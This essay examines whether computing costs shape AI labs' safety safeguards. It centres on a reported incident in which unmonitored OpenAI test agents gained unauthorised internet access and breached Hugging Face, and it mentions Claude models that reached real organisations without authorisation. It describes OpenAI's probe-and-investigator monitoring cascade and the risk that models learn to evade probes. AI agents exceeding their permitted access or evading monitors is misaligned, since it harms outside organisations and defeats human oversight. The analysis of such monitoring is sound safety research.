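Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Neither he nor OpenAI's summary of the incident mentioned cost.

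If monitoring had been free and effortless, OpenAI could have run it on every workload without first judging which were dangerous. By monitoring only its riskiest work, it may have been saving chips or engineers' time, or avoiding inconvenience to researchers. Cost is therefore a reasonable inference, but nobody has documented it as the cause.

Other facts weaken the inference that OpenAI left out safeguards to save computing. The tests also lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products, which take very little computing to run. OpenAI later found that adding these could reduce its agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company ran the tests without the classifiers that block cyberattacks because it wanted to measure what the models could do. For the same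 reason, it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to save computing, it could have cut that reasoning first.

OpenAI also failed to act on warnings it already had. An internal team noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the tests continued afterwards. More computing would not have fixed this failure to act on warnings. In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up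 wrongly.

Wider monitoring might well have prevented the breach. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Monitoring did help with another internal model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. In a post that the blogger thezvi quoted in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI said it had monitored a small internal deployment and seen unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It paused access, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

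### The pause and the 20% estimate

Right after discovering the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the runs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that other research, other training and its customers' products continued.

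OpenAI paused development partly because of the breach and partly because it concluded on August 7 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the level of cyberattack ability that its Preparedness Framework calls critical. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

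OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is less than 0.04% of OpenAI's recent annualized revenue of over $40 billion, so the delay to research probably hurt the company more.

The new monitoring works as a cascade. Activation probes score every token a model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators examine the model's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to stop the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

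OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since August 7, it has also required the monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads.

Some accounts overstated the share of computing that monitoring uses. The Next Web called it "a fifth of the machine", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described a fifth of a computing cluster being used to monitor other models. If the monitored work uses 100 units of computing, monitoring adds 20, which is a sixth of the combined 120. Monitoring takes an even smaller share of the whole company's computing. A lab that monitored 30% of its computing at this overhead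 would need 6% more in total. OpenAI has not disclosed what share it monitors.

The overhead is still high for a system that starts with probes that need very little computing, as Anthropic's does at roughly 1%. The investigators probably account for most of it. In the cascade formula, a 20% overhead could mean that an investigator using as much computing as the original work examines a fifth of it, or that one using four times as much examines a twentieth. Either is plausible, because an agent in a cybersecurity test does many things that look suspicious and an investigator has to follow a long chain of actions.

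Using probes during reinforcement learning also creates a risk that the model will learn to evade them, which doesn't arise when probes only screen customers' requests. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's published probe systems deal with misuse and leave open whether this could happen. OpenAI now runs probes during reinforcement learning. If a model learned to evade them, the later and more expensive stages would never examine its behaviour.

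OpenAI says that customers won't pay for the monitoring. A spokesperson told Thomas Claburn of The Register that the cost reflects internal research, a statement repeated in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* and summarized in Techmeme's *OpenAI says new monitoring and security safeguards will add 20% compute overhead*. The concession is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI doesn't bill customers separately for research and eventually has to recover its research costs from customers or investors. Research computing isn't part of the direct cost of serving customers, so it reduces the company's overall profit without changing the gross margin on each answer, although eWeek expected the overhead to squeeze margins.

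Whether OpenAI will keep paying is less certain. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that the effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted and how strong it was would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. The Next Web reported that OpenAI doesn't expect a profit before 2030 and is preparing to list its shares.

The cost of monitoring could also grow quickly. Six more months of the growth Emberson described in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* would multiply use by 64. If monitoring overhead stayed at the same percentage, monitoring would also need 64 times as much computing. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to lower that percentage, either by making the monitors more efficient or by passing less work to the investigators.

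The 20% overhead estimated for research agents in August may not apply to protecting ordinary customer traffic. The estimate covered training, evaluations and a model that OpenAI began to sell only in September. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers for internal monitoring: probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. It treats customers' use of Astra separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also distinguishes containing research models and monitoring internal use from protecting customer deployments.

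### Other decisions

The table compares OpenAI's two monitoring decisions with four by other labs. "Inferred" means the lab gave another reason for the decision, but saving compute would help explain it.

| Decision | Reason the lab gave | Was computing cost a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI left some tests with tools unmonitored before July 2026 | It underestimated the model | Inferred |
| OpenAI expanded monitoring in August 2026 | More dangerous models | No, it accepted a higher cost |
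| Anthropic replaced its first classifiers with cheaper ones | Overhead and wrongful refusals | Documented |
| Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026 | Delays and usage limits | Inferred |
| Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters in August 2026 | False alarms | Not documented |
| Moonshot removed cyberattack material from training | Limiting misuse | No |

Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest case of cost changing a safeguard. The company acknowledged that computing overhead and refusals made its first version less viable, and it responded with the cheaper designs described earlier. It chose better engineering, which is one of the alternatives that, according to the fourth premise, labs pass over.

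Cost may still have delayed this protection, since customers had to wait for a version that was practical to deploy. If a lab's models become more dangerous while an affordable safeguard is still in development, its safety margin can shrink even though it hasn't weakened any existing safeguards.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This safeguard adds nothing to the cost of an answer, and it lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

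The removal also suits a model whose weights anyone can download, because a host can't undo it without training the model further. The drawback is that the model loses abilities useful to people who defend computer systems, since they need many of the same skills as attackers. The protection was also modest, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than the previous model, which had scored 33%.

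A safeguard that uses little computing can still cost a lab money if customers object to it. Anthropic requires business customers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Stored conversations help a lab spot misuse spread over many requests that each look innocent on their own. OpenAI argues in *Our commitment to zero data retention* that such requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations.

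OpenAI is testing a system that looks for patterns across related conversations without letting its staff read them. Before this, its checks for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately. Customers can keep the content on infrastructure they control or in storage encrypted with their own keys. The system discards the data after analysis and retains only a narrow signal about any abuse it finds. Anthropic accepted the risk of losing customers to keep its safeguard, while OpenAI tried to get similar protection without losing them. Both decisions show that a lab may care more about lost sales than about the computing a check uses, though neither is about serving costs.

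The best evidence that labs can put other work ahead of safety when they allocate chips comes from safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team had never come close to receiving that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

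The team didn't run any product's filters, so that shortfall didn't weaken them, but it may have slowed work that later models need. The 20% of its computing that OpenAI pledged in 2023 is also unrelated to the 20% overhead of 2026, which is OpenAI's estimate of how much monitoring adds to particular workloads.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

A lab that considers only its own finances will run a safeguard when it costs less than the loss it can expect the safeguard to prevent:

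C < (p0 − p1) × L

C is the yearly cost of the safeguard, p0 is the chance of a serious incident in a year without it, p1 is the chance with it, and L is what an incident costs the lab.

In an example with invented figures, a lab spends $500 million a year on computing for its agents, and monitoring them adds 20%, or $100 million. Monitoring lowers the chance of a serious incident from 10% a year to 4%, and an incident would do $5 billion of damage. Monitoring therefore prevents an average loss of $300 million a year (0.06 × $5 billion), three times what it costs.

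If the lab bears the whole loss, it will pay for the monitoring. But much of the damage from a cyberattack or a weapon falls on people who have no contract with the lab. The table shows how the lab's decision changes if those people bear 80% of the loss.

| Situation (invented figures) | Lab's loss per incident | Average loss prevented per year | Cost of monitoring per year | Does it pay for the lab? |
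|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab bears all the damage | $5 billion | $300 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Outsiders bear 80% | $1 billion | $60 million | $100 million | No |
| Outsiders bear 80%, and a $1 billion fine always follows | $2 billion | $120 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Outsiders bear 80%, and the fine follows half of incidents | $1.5 billion on average | $90 million | $100 million | No |
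| Outsiders bear 80%, and overhead falls to 5% | $1 billion | $60 million | $25 million | Yes |

When outsiders bear 80% of the damage, the lab saves a net $40 million a year by leaving the monitoring out. Outsiders lose $240 million a year on average, so everyone together is $200 million worse off. The monitoring would pay for itself for the lab only if the lab bore at least a third of the damage.

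Cheaper monitoring can solve the same problem without changing who pays. The lab in the example would run its monitors voluntarily at any overhead below 12%. At 1%, monitoring would cost $5 million a year, and the lab would pay for it even if outsiders bore 98% of the damage. This is a good reason to value research on probes and cascades even if they catch no more attacks than the methods they replace.

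Monitoring is harder to justify when chips are scarce, because the lab could use them to earn money instead. If the $100 million of computing used for monitoring could have earned the lab three times that amount, the full cost of monitoring is $300 million. A lab that bore all the damage would then barely break even on monitoring.

The calculation also depends on what the lab believes about the risk. Suppose it thinks monitoring would lower the chance of an incident by one percentage point, when the true figure is six. It would then expect monitoring to prevent only $50 million in losses a year, and wouldn't spend $100 million on it even if the lab had to pay for all the damage. An observer who saw only that the monitors were missing couldn't tell whether the lab was unwilling to spend the money or had misjudged the risk. Pachocki's explanation is consistent with this kind of misjudgment,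 though it doesn't rule out that cost mattered too.

### Pressures in favour of safeguards

The most direct financial reason for a lab to deploy safeguards is to keep its customers. In the earlier example, a lab spends 35 of every 100 in revenue on serving. For that lab, a safeguard that adds 1% to serving costs pays for itself if it prevents the loss of about 0.5% of revenue, while one that adds 23.7% would have to prevent the loss of about 13%. A business that lets an agent work in its systems has good reason to leave after a serious failure, so the cheaper safeguard probably saves the lab more than it costs, but the expensive one may not.

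But customers can respond only to what they notice. A company will notice if its agent leaks its records, but it can't see that a lab has raised the threshold of a weapons filter, and it wouldn't be the victim if the filter failed. Customers therefore press labs harder to prevent harm to themselves than to strangers, and some object to the data storage that helps labs detect misuse.

Liability could make labs pay for harm to strangers. It works best when everyone knows who caused the damage, as in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI publicly accepted that its models had caused it. When a criminal gets past a filter and uses the answer in an attack, the criminal is the obvious culprit. The victim may never learn which model the criminal used, and even a victim who did would have to show that a better filter would have stopped the request.

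Regulators can fine a lab even if no victim sues. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion, enough to fund a good deal of monitoring. As in the example, the effect depends on how likely the fine is. The Next Web noted that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. A lab could therefore face the weakest legal pressure over its unreleased models, which may be its most dangerous.

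OpenAI's directors also have an unusual legal duty to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. This was one of 20 concessions OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured as a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, considers it the most important. Taken literally, the duty rules out weakening a safeguard to improve profits. But directors are unlikely to decide how many requests a probe should escalate, and the duty has little effect if nobody tells them that a manager has changed the threshold.

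Published commitments appear to have affected what OpenAI did in August. Its framework called for a pause at the critical level, and the company paused some training when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. The commitment is weaker than a law because OpenAI wrote it and is now rewriting it. The company had dissolved its preparedness team in July and, The Next Web reports, described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible listing. OpenAI began selling Astra in September, so the pause didn't keep the model off the market for long.

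A lab that slows down also has to consider what its rivals will do. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue. Both companies signed a letter urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. A lab that expects its rivals to skip an expensive safeguard has one more reason to skip it too. If every lab had to meet the same monitoring standard, none would fall behind by paying for monitoring.

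Employees can press for safeguards from inside a lab, and they know about changes that customers and regulators can't see. In November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

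Those employees were worried about controlling the models, and the report doesn't show that either company had cut safeguards to save money. Their concern does make such cuts riskier, because labs depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find other work. Employees lose some of that influence when the most worried among them leave. The Next Web, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI had lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff by August.
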